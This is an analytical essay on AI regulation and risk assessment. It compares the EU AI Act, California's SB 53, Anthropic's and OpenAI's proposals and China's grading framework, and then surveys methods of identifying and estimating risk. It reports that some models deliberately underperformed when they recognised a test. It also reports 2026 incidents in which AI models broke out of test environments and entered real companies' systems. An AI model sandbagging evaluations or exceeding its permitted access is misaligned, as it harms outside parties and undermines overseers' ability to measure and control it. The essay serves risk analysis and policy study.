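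One argument for deciding coverage by use is that harm mostly depends on use. A ranking method that can cause harm in other uses does no damage when it sorts films. A stated use also gives the assessor something definite to test. But the provider states the use, and can word it to stay outside the list of covered uses. The list can also only include uses that its drafters have thought of.

A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act covers some systems regardless of their stated purpose. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply to systems designed to produce such output. They also apply where such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible because the system lacks reasonable safeguards,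 so a general image generator can be covered even if its maker doesn't list this use.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The high-risk rules will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products under existing safety law from 2 August 2028.

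Orrick attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves standards bodies to turn them into tests. A company that follows the official standard can presume that it complies. Without a standard, the agency in Case A would have to guess what accuracy a regulator would accept for a benefits queue. The European Commission, which proposed the delay in November 2025, also cited member states that had been slow to set up national authorities.

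The postponement lasts longer for systems already in use. Those on the market before December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the agency starts using its model in February 2027, it could run it for three and a half years before the high-risk rules applied. At 40 misplaced urgent claims a year, 140 households would be affected. Data protection and discrimination law would still cover them, but they would go without the protection of Article 27's impact assessment during that time. The arrangement also gives any organisation with a doubtful system a reason to launch it early.

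The EU kept to its timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, so the developer in Case B already has duties in force. The duties for the agency in Case A have not yet taken effect, even though assessors know far more about how to examine the agency's model.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The rules for AI models with no particular purpose were a late addition to the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 classified systems by "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This works for a model that ranks welfare claims. But a model with no particular purpose had no obvious place in the scheme, and its provider could stay out of the high-risk tier by not naming a high-risk purpose.

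EU member states noticed before the public did that the draft AI Act left a gap around general-purpose systems. Their common position of December 2022, adopted a week after ChatGPT came out, would have extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, with the details left to a later implementing act. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed separate duties for "foundation models". That autumn France, Germany and Italy pushed back, preferring codes of conduct. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on basic duties for every general-purpose model and extra ones for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

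The Act classifies applications by use and models by capability. Both classifications apply when a customer gives a general agent a particular job. If a welfare office used the Case B agent to decide who qualifies for benefits, the agent could become a high-risk system and the office could take on a provider's duties.

### By training compute

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. At 6 × 10^25 operations, the agent in Case B exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one, even though it will be more capable than anything yet released.

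A major advantage of compute over the alternatives is that developers know the figure before training begins, because they have to reserve and pay for the chips. The law can therefore impose duties before a system exists. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 floating-point operations or of learning that it will. Auditors can check the declared figure against electricity and cloud bills. Training at this scale is also too expensive for most small organisations, so the law does not need to exempt them.

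The trouble is that the link between compute and ability keeps moving. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If an ability needs C operations today, then after t years it needs

C / 6^t

An ability that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. It would drop below the EU's threshold after roughly 15 months. A developer could then train a model with that ability without reaching either threshold, even though the law had not changed.

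EU negotiators chose the threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that took 10^25 operations then would take about 4.6 × 10^22 three years later. That is below the 10^23 that the Commission's 2025 guidelines use as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all. The sixfold figure is an average, and the compute needed for some abilities surely falls more slowly, but even a threefold annual fall would reduce it by a factor of 27 over three years.

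Anthropic's own figures now show that a model can lead the field while staying below the compute threshold in California's SB 53. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates had usually been too high. If Anthropic counts fine-tuning as the statute does, those models are not "frontier models" in California. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer because of another model, so the figures don't show that the company is exempt from SB 53.

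Because progress spreads unevenly, lowering the threshold every year to keep up would also bring in many mediocre models from developers who use their compute badly. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, makes the problem worse because it passes on ability for a fraction of the original compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which may be a reason to look at a company's total computing power as well as at single training runs.

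### By developer size

SB 53 adds a second test, based on revenue. A frontier developer counts as "large", and takes on the statute's heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Companies of that size can afford compliance staff, and there are few enough of them for a regulator to know each one. The test spares smaller developers, such as a university laboratory that trains a large model once, the expense of a legal department.

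However, revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory can spend billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells anything, as the developer in Case B does. A small team can publish a model's weights for anyone to copy. Because the test uses last year's revenue, a company that grows very fast takes on the heavier duties late.

In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a version that deals with the first of these problems. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Case B developer meets the spending test, though not the revenue test. The proposal suits Anthropic in some respects, since it leaves out small competitors but covers the large ones. It would also cover Anthropic itself, and its compute threshold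 is a tenth of California's.

The EU mostly lightens small companies' duties rather than exempting them. The Omnibus extended several concessions, including simpler documentation and lower caps on fines, to a new class of "small mid-cap" companies with fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A small company that sells a high-risk hiring tool must still meet the high-risk requirements. That seems right for narrow systems, because the vendor's size makes no difference to a rejected applicant.

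### By measured capability

The simplest approach would be to regulate systems based on what they can do. Anthropic concedes in its June framework that dangerous models may come to need less compute and that a capability threshold may then make sense. Several developers already use capability thresholds in their voluntary safety frameworks, and a table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows how much their approaches differ. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bases its thresholds on scores on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. Another developer sorts systems into three levels of risk and does not deploy those in the highest.

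Outsiders can easily check a public benchmark, but its questions can end up in the training data, which makes the results unreliable. A private test avoids this, though outsiders then have to trust whoever runs it. Measured ability also varies with the test setup, so a careless tester will tend to underestimate it. TC260's Framework 3.0 cites industry reports of models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse. If coverage depends on test scores, such a model could be wrongly left out.

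Another weakness is that nobody can measure the capabilities of the agent in Case B until the developer has trained at least part of it, and by then someone could steal it. Tests during training help, but a law that relied on capability alone would not cover the agent while the developer was still planning it.

A measure that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 might avoid some of these problems. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

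A language model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece, or token. For a passage of N tokens in which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the tokens that actually came next,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A perfect predictor would score 1. Better algorithms and more compute both lower perplexity, so a limit on perplexity would not become outdated the way a limit on compute does. Developers can also track perplexity during training.

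Perplexity depends partly on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, so that the natural logarithms of their token probabilities sum to −400 for both. If one model splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their perplexities are e² and e^1.6, or about 7.4 and 5.0. A regulator would have to score models per character to compare them fairly. It would also have to choose the text, since a model may predict legal English well and computer code badly.

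Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but had three objections to the measure. The first was that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. The second was that developers can game it easily, particularly when it is used as a limit, because any competent engineer can produce a bad score on purpose. The third was that a limit would push developers near it towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. This can make a model much better at carrying out a long task without making it better at predicting text.

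Perplexity is probably more useful for flagging models for review than for deciding which ones are covered. An unexpected drop would give a regulator reason to look closely at a model, whatever its compute. But the score alone would not establish whether the agent in Case B could break into a bank.

### China's grading by three factors

China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, sorted risks by kind but did not grade them, as DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) noted in a comparison with the AI Act. The second version added grades in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Assessors base the grade on the application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application.

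This approach is closer to a matrix than to a single scale because it considers several features of a system at once. TC260 kept the same three factors in Framework 3.0. China National Radio's *Key Points of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) reports that the new version puts more weight on grading and on matching measures to the grade.

"Level of intelligence" comes closest to an official scale from weak AI to strong AI, but the principle that introduces it gives no unit, such as a test score or an amount of compute. The preface hints at what TC260 fears at the upper end, warning that AI already shows signs of improving itself and that people may lose the ability to foresee or control the technology's speed and direction. In Hangzhou Net's *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again* (2026), Wen Yuheng explains that the framework now lists the risks of agents separately because what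 they do in software has begun to affect the physical world. Together, these passages suggest that a higher level means more independence in action, not just more knowledge.

A separate Chinese standard has numbered levels of intelligence, though only for consumer devices. ITHome's *First Test Results for AI Device Intelligence Grading* (2026) describes four: responding (L1), acting as a tool (L2), assisting (L3) and collaborating (L4). All 11 mobile devices in the first results were rated L3, but manufacturers choose which devices to submit, so the results are weak evidence about phones in general. The standard leaves the definition of L4 to later revisions, once the industry has developed further, so the levels defined so far stop about where strong AI would start.

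The three factors are also harder to apply to Case B than to Case A. Case A has a sensitive scenario, a low level of intelligence and a small scale, so it might be graded moderate or considerable. For Case B, the developer can predict a high level of intelligence and hope for a large scale, but the scenario is unknown until customers choose it. An assessor could assume the worst plausible scenario, which would put nearly every general agent in the top grade, or wait for customers to choose, which would repeat the gap in the EU's 2021 draft.

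Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, described the grading in version 2.0 as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and noted that its drafters wanted regulators in each sector to adapt it. TC260 began recruiting organisations to write a formal standard ten days after that version appeared and published a draft on 15 July 2026, but the standard for the five grades is not yet final. Both China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments. China Briefing interprets the 14-month comment period as a sign that the committee expects a lot of input from industry. The year could also be a mistake for 2026, since Chinese standards bodies usually allow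 60 days for comments and 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication.

### How the law can move a boundary

Passing a new statute is the slowest way to change which systems are covered. The Omnibus took about eight months to go from proposal to law, which is quick for the EU. At a sixfold drop per year, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen by a factor of about three in that time.

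The AI Act lets the Commission change some of the boundaries of what is covered through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block within three months. The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Under Article 51, it can also change the training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations, or add benchmarks to it, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

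The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider of a model above the compute threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

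Suppose the developer of Case B rebuilds the same agent a year later with a sixth of the compute, exactly 10^25 operations. The Act would not presume that the new model poses systemic risk, because the presumption applies only above that figure. The Commission could still designate the model, and designation suits cases like this, but it would need evidence of what the agent can do or how widely people use it. Most of that evidence arrives after release.

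Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, with procedural and judicial safeguards against too much discretion. Developers can fairly expect to know the rules before they spend a billion dollars on a training run, and they couldn't if officials were able to change the criteria overnight. But criteria that only a legislature can change will usually be out of date.

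### Both cases under each regime

The classifications below use the illustrative numbers and assume that each system would be used or sold where the rule applies.

| Boundary | Case A: ranking welfare claims | Case B: planned general-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, by use | Probably high-risk, with compliance due by August 2030 if the agency starts before December 2027 | Not high-risk until someone gives it a listed use |
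| AI Act, general-purpose models | Outside: the model does one task | Presumed to have systemic risk, at 6 × 10^25 operations |
| SB 53 | Outside | Outside: below 10^26 operations, so revenue never comes into it |
| Anthropic's proposal | Outside | Covered through compute and research spending |
| Capability threshold | Outside: it has no dangerous general abilities | Unknown until tests during or after training |
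| China's five grades | Perhaps moderate or considerable | No settled grade without a scenario |

Only the use-based rules in the EU and China cover the agency's model. If a government replaced them with a compute threshold because it considered frontier models the real danger, claimants would have only whatever protection other laws gave them.

The developer's duties in California depend heavily on how much compute it uses for training. If it raised the planned compute from 6 × 10^25 to just over 10^26, the agent would become a frontier model under SB 53, and the developer, with revenue of $300 million, would have the statute's lighter set of duties. It could avoid those duties by training more efficiently and staying below the threshold, and the agent might be just as capable.

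## Identifying the risks of systems that do not exist yet

Once a law covers a system, someone has to work out how the system could hurt people. In Case A, staff can read last year's files, talk to welfare advisers and look up what happened when other agencies automated their queues. The developer in Case B has to find an agent's risks before it has trained the agent or met the customers. Five methods are common, and most serious assessments combine them because each misses different risks.

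### Lists of known risks

The easiest way to start identifying risks is to use an existing list. Researchers publish catalogues of AI risks, security specialists keep a matrix of known attacks on AI systems, and incident databases record past harms. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a developer drop a listed risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and that the developer record the reason.

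Lists contain risks that people have already seen or imagined. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many incident databases favour events that attracted attention, because they rely on voluntary reports, and these events may not be the most likely or the worst. A long list can also look complete when it isn't. Ziosi and colleagues also find that many of the safety frameworks developers write for themselves focus on a model's abilities and tendencies and less on how customers will set it up, although the setup can make a harmless model dangerous.

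Breaking the entries in a list of risks into features makes the gaps easier to spot. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the model causes it by succeeding or by failing, and whether a person or an AI is in charge. An assessor can change one or two of these and check whether the result is on the list. For example, a criminal using a model to attack a company is a standard entry. Removing the criminal gives a model that attacks a company without anyone intending it, which is much easier to overlook.

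### Scenarios and structured what-ifs

A scenario describes how a harm could come about. For the next year or two, assessors mostly extend current trends. For later periods, they invent situations that seem credible. The British government's AI scenarios, for example, range from gradual adoption to global catastrophe.

Engineers have more disciplined methods than open discussion. In a hazard and operability study, a team states what each part of a system should do and then applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to find deviations. Suppose the design for Case B states that the agent stops all its work within one second of a customer's command. Applying "no", the team considers an agent that carries on working, and applying "less", one that stops the task on the screen but leaves three others running in the background. The team can write down both deviations before training, and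 might never have thought of the second without the guide words.

Analysts use guide words to find ways a system could deviate from its stated design intent, but a general-purpose agent has few stated intents. The method also examines one deviation at a time, while many harms appear only after other companies have built the model into their own products. Scenarios can also mislead, because a detailed one is more convincing than a vague one even though each added condition makes it less likely. It is safer to use scenarios to find risks and to estimate the likelihood of those risks separately.

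### Working backwards from a harm

Instead of imagining what a system might do, an assessor can start with an injury and work out what it would take to cause it. A fault tree joins the causes with "and" where all are necessary and with "or" where any one is enough. For Case B, a simple tree for money leaving a customer's account without permission might be:

unauthorised payment = access to payments AND ability to complete one unaided AND (criminal's instruction OR misread task) AND no human check in time

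The developer can use the tree to decide what to test (whether the agent can complete a payment unaided) and what to control (access and human checks). Harm can occur by this route only if all four conditions joined by "and" are met. Nuclear plants and airlines combine fault trees with event trees, which trace the possible consequences of a first failure. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, with steps small enough to measure.

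Chin maps such pathways for six catastrophic risks, each running from a hazard through an event to its consequences. Where possible, he treats the model's capabilities as the hazard, since the same knowledge of biology can be used for medical research or to build a weapon. He also prefers "risk modelling" to the more common "threat modelling", because a threat implies an attacker and some AI harms don't involve one.

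Working backwards can't identify a harm that nobody thought to put at the top of the tree. It also works poorly for harms with no clear sequence, such as companies cutting corners because their rivals do. Chin cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which every part of a complicated system appears to work as intended but small failures still combine into a disaster. A tree drawn part by part would probably miss that combination.

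### Open-ended testing

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Most red teams look for particular problems, such as whether the system will help with a cyberattack, but open-ended red teaming has no fixed list. Campos and colleagues recommend that both staff and outsiders do open-ended red teaming, with a systematic method, relevant expertise and enough time and access. They also recommend that developers promise not to suppress what outsiders find.

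In one of their examples, risk assessors at first worried mainly about dangerous knowledge that a model had picked up in training. Models then became able to read very long documents, so a user could supply the knowledge instead. Assessors therefore needed to include that route to harm separately in the risk model, even if training had left the knowledge out.

Before training, the developer in Case B can test only its previous model, which will show some of the new agent's habits but none of its new abilities. Rare behaviour is a problem even after training. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each independent task, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tasks is

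1 − (1 − p)^n

If the agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a red team that runs 1,000 tasks has a 9.5% chance of seeing it, and would need to run about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Customers running a million tasks a day would encounter it about 100 times daily. Good red teams improve these odds by testing where trouble is likely, but that again depends on someone's idea of where to look.

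### Structured expert judgement

The Delphi method collects expert opinions while keeping any one person from dominating the discussion. Experts answer separately and anonymously, a coordinator shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts then revise their answers over one or more rounds. Campos and colleagues suggest using it narrowly, to ask experts which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of breaking into a large company rose by ten percentage points. Evaluators could then use that task to test models for this risk.

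Experts know things that nobody has written down, and they can consider a system that doesn't exist yet. But they may share the same mistaken assumptions, in which case further rounds only make them more confident. The choice of experts matters as much as the procedure, and for Case A the panel would need welfare advisers as well as computer scientists.

### How well people have forecast AI

There is now some evidence about how far to trust such judgements. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on other questions) predicted AI results, among other things. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares those predictions with what happened. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcome that occurred by mid-2025.

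| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the group with the better general record was less accurate. Another of the institute's studies, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), found a more worrying error. Most participants expected no AI to match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory questions until after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the study came out.

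These are test results, and people who underestimate a score have not necessarily underestimated the resulting harm. Four related questions are also a small sample. But all the errors were underestimates, which leave a risk assessor with too little time.

Current forecasts differ widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports when its panel expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It also predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in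 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

Different definitions explain little of the gap, since an AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would also come close to meeting the institute's milestone. Timing may explain more, because the institute polled its panel in April and May, before AI settled several famous mathematical problems that summer and autumn. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is weak evidence for a claim about nearly all human work. But panels like the institute's have a record of underestimating AI progress. The developer in Case B can't determine which forecast is right, so it should identify risks both for the agent it plans to build and for one that turns out much more capable.

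### Commitment 2 of the EU Code

The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice builds several of these methods into one procedure. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Under Commitment 2, a company that signs must identify the systemic risks of its model and then develop scenarios for each. Four risks are always on the list:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes it much easier to cause attacks or accidents with such materials, or makes their effects much worse.
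- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The company must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to mental health, harm to animals and concentration of power. To identify risks, the company uses general research, experience with similar models, records of incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office or its scientific panel.

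Next, it analyses the nature and sources of each candidate risk. The Code divides sources into capabilities, propensities (what the model tends to do) and affordances (what its setting lets it do, such as the tools it can reach). Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks neglect the sources in this last group. Under the Code's precautionary principle, companies should also consider where adoption and research are heading, so a risk can belong on the list before the evidence is complete.

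A candidate risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. These conditions keep the work manageable but could exclude serious problems. If the agent in Case B sent poor claimants to the back of queues in a thousand offices, its developer could argue that much weaker models do the same, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced ones. The offices would then have to find the problem themselves.

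*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the code's signatories. Meta announced that it would not sign (CSET, 2025), so it must show by other means that it has assessed its models' systemic risks.

### Why most of the work belongs before training

The Code requires a full round of risk identification at least before a model goes on the market, with lighter checks throughout development. Campos and colleagues want most of the work finished before the final training run, because some protections take a long time to build and because a team that studies risks well before release is under less commercial pressure to overlook them.

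Suppose the developer in Case B needs nine months to build storage that could withstand a determined thief, and four months to train the agent. If the developer identifies theft as a risk only after training, it must either hold back the finished agent for nine months or keep the agent somewhere it knows is unsafe. Identifying the risk a year earlier would avoid the delay, because the storage would be ready by the time training ended.

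Much of the work can be done before training. A developer can go through the known risks, draw the risk pathways and decide which test results would cause concern. It can also use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation, to predict which of those results to expect. Measuring the model and open-ended red teaming have to wait until training is under way.

Campos and colleagues base their case for early assessment on practice in other industries, and no developer has published a comparison of early and late assessment. Scaling laws predict average performance better than they predict when a particular ability will appear, so an early list of risks will contain mistakes. Campos and colleagues accept that developers must revise the list as results come in, and also warn that people could lose control of a system while it is still in training. Partly for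 that reason, an early list with mistakes still seems better than a late one.

### The dispute over anticipatory ethics

Philosophers have argued for about two decades over whether anyone should make ethical judgements about technology that doesn't exist yet. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012), the philosopher Philip Brey proposed a method with three levels of analysis. At the technology level, an analyst looks for problems that come with almost any version of the technology. At the artefact level, the analyst considers the products people are likely to build, and at the application level, how people will use them. The analyst identifies likely products and uses from forecasts and expert surveys, checks them for conflicts with a list of values such as autonomy, privacy and justice, and then evaluates how serious each conflict is.

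For Case B, a problem at the technology level is that an agent acts for days while nobody watches. At the artefact level, the developer might sell a version that can read a customer's email and pay bills. At the application level, a welfare office might use the agent to rank claims. Brey's method is most reliable at the technology level, because that problem will arise whatever the customers do, while each further level depends on more guesses.

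The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann had already criticised this kind of reasoning in *If and Then* (2007), which was about nanotechnology. He argued that speculative ethics begins with an "if" and moves to a "then" that demands attention now. For example, if people could stop ageing, then society would have to decide who may live for ever. The reader starts to worry about that decision and forgets that nobody knows how to stop ageing, treating the speculation almost as fact. Nordmann also thought that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to remote futures have less for the technologies they already face.

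Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, replied to objections of this kind in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He agrees that nobody can predict how the world will go, and proposes that analysts consider only what lies within a "technological horizon", the futures that people can reasonably understand from today's systems and institutions. Within that horizon, they would look for features that make particular harms more likely, without claiming that the harms will happen. For example, agents sold by large platform companies would tend to concentrate power in those companies.

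Lazar thinks anticipation is worthwhile when technology is moving fast, research can reach the public quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and someone can still influence them. He believes AI meets these conditions, though he admits that the speed of adoption is contested. His main example is discrimination by machine learning. The damage so far has been smaller than people might have feared from the early literature, and he credits the researchers who warned about it. He may well be right, but the claim is hard to test because a prevented harm looks much like one that was never going to happen.

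Lazar answers that concern for future risks need not draw attention away from present ones, and that whether it does is an empirical question. His claim that conditional projections cannot plausibly add to hype is less convincing, because Nordmann's complaint was that readers lose track of the condition, which they can do however carefully an essay states it.

Lazar doubts that ethics beyond the horizon is generally useful, but he suspects that even transformative AI lies within that horizon. Such systems would probably resemble today's in design, come from the same companies and enter a society much like the present one. The forecasting record partly supports him. Several abilities that experts had forecast for the 2030s arrived by 2025, so for AI the "if" has often come true sooner than critics of speculation would have expected. Nordmann's warning is still useful as a rule for keeping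 records. In Case B, an entry in the developer's risk list should state its condition, such as "if the agent can complete a payment unaided", and the test that would show whether it holds.

### The 2026 test incidents as a check

Events in the summer of 2026 provided an unplanned test of these methods. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

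Anthropic then searched its own records and, on 30 July, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. A fourth case came to light later. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access.

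Existing frameworks had listed most of the relevant risks and their sources. The Code requires developers to consider four risks, including cyber offence and loss of control. Its list of risk sources includes a model's ability to act autonomously, its ability to recognise when it is being tested, weak security around it, and "lawlessness", a tendency to act without reasonable regard for legal duties. Campos and colleagues had written that harm could occur before release and that developers may need to contain a model as well as protect it from theft.

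However, the Code's descriptions of the two risks do not fit the events well. It describes cyber offence mainly as help for malicious attackers, but nobody in these tests wanted an attack on a real company. It describes loss of control as people being unable to direct or stop a model, but Anthropic's models were pursuing the task they had been given. The incidents fell between the two categories because they were competent attacks that no person intended, a combination that Chin's dimensions would have pointed to.

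A safety test can itself cause harm, which neither the Code's list of sources nor the framework by Campos and colleagues spelled out. Both treat testing as a way to measure danger. But a cybersecurity test instructs a capable model to attack, and testers often remove the model's usual safeguards to see its full ability. After that, only the isolation of the test environment protects outsiders. Anthropic acknowledged in July that an environment containing only fictional targets may seem low-risk, and that it needed to change how it models such threats.

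The company's own testing had a related gap. In its September assessment, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its pre-release tests "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had already seen milder forms of the behaviour, including reckless actions and reasoning that explained away inconvenient evidence. But it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and set a task with no solution within the permitted area, the conditions that made the behaviour dangerous.

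The problem was hard to notice partly because it was rare. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. The review also missed some records, so the fourth case emerged only in August. A much wider search of roughly 481 million records found no others of similar severity. The low rate is only partly reassuring, since most of the test runs may never have given the model a way to gain such access.

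What-if analysis, the simplest method, might have worked best. A team using it would probably have asked within the first hour whether the test environment was connected to the internet, and then checked. Information about near misses could also have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) indicates that OpenAI had some notice, and the Code includes near misses in the information that companies should use to identify risks.

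For Case B, the developer should include its own test programme in its list of risks. The entries should cover an environment that everyone wrongly believes is sealed, an agent whose instructions misdescribe its surroundings, and an outside contractor who understands the set-up differently from the developer. The developer should list these risks before the first test during training, because by then it may already have an agent more capable than the ones that got out in 2026.

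## Estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be

To decide which of the listed risks deserve the most attention, the assessor needs to know how often each harm would happen and how bad it would be. The agency in Case A can find this out largely by counting past claims, while the developer in Case B must combine smaller guesses into an estimate.

### Counting past cases

With the eviction rule in place, the agency's model misplaced 40 of last year's 10,000 urgent claims, a rate of 0.4%. If that is the true rate, chance alone will push the total above the agency's limit of 50 in about one year in twenty. If staff had reread only 1,000 urgent claims and found 4 misplaced, the rate would be the same, but a 95% confidence interval would run from 11 to 102 households a year, too wide for the agency to tell whether it was within its limit.

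The agency can also estimate severity from its files. Caseworkers ranking by hand misplaced 90 urgent claims a year. If 6 of those households lost their homes, the same rate among the 40 households that the model misplaces would mean two or three losing theirs. This estimate is shaky because six is a small number and the model delays different people from the ones caseworkers delayed. Counting also assumes that next year will resemble last year. A new claim form or a jump in rents could break that assumption, though the monthly checks of the slow queue should reveal the problem fairly soon.

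### Building an estimate for Case B

Suppose the developer in Case B worries that criminals will use its agent to break into the networks of mid-sized companies. Nobody has done this with the agent, which doesn't exist, but people have broken into companies without it. The developer can therefore split the scenario into quantities that experts can estimate separately:

expected yearly loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

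Estimating harm begins with the rate at which it occurs without AI. For illustration, if criminals make 200 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs the victim $2 million, the expected loss is $20 million a year.

The developer then estimates how much the agent would change each quantity. Attempts might rise to 300, because less skilled criminals could join in, and the chance of success might rise to 8%. If the loss per success stays the same, the total is $48 million. The $28 million that the agent adds is the marginal risk.

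The 8% chance of success is uncertain, so the developer asks experts for a range as well as a best guess. The table shows how the result changes when one input moves across its range and the others stay at their best guesses.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 300 | 250–400 | $40m–$64m |
| Chance of success | 8% | 5–15% | $30m–$90m |
| Loss per success | $2m | $1.5m–$3m | $36m–$72m |

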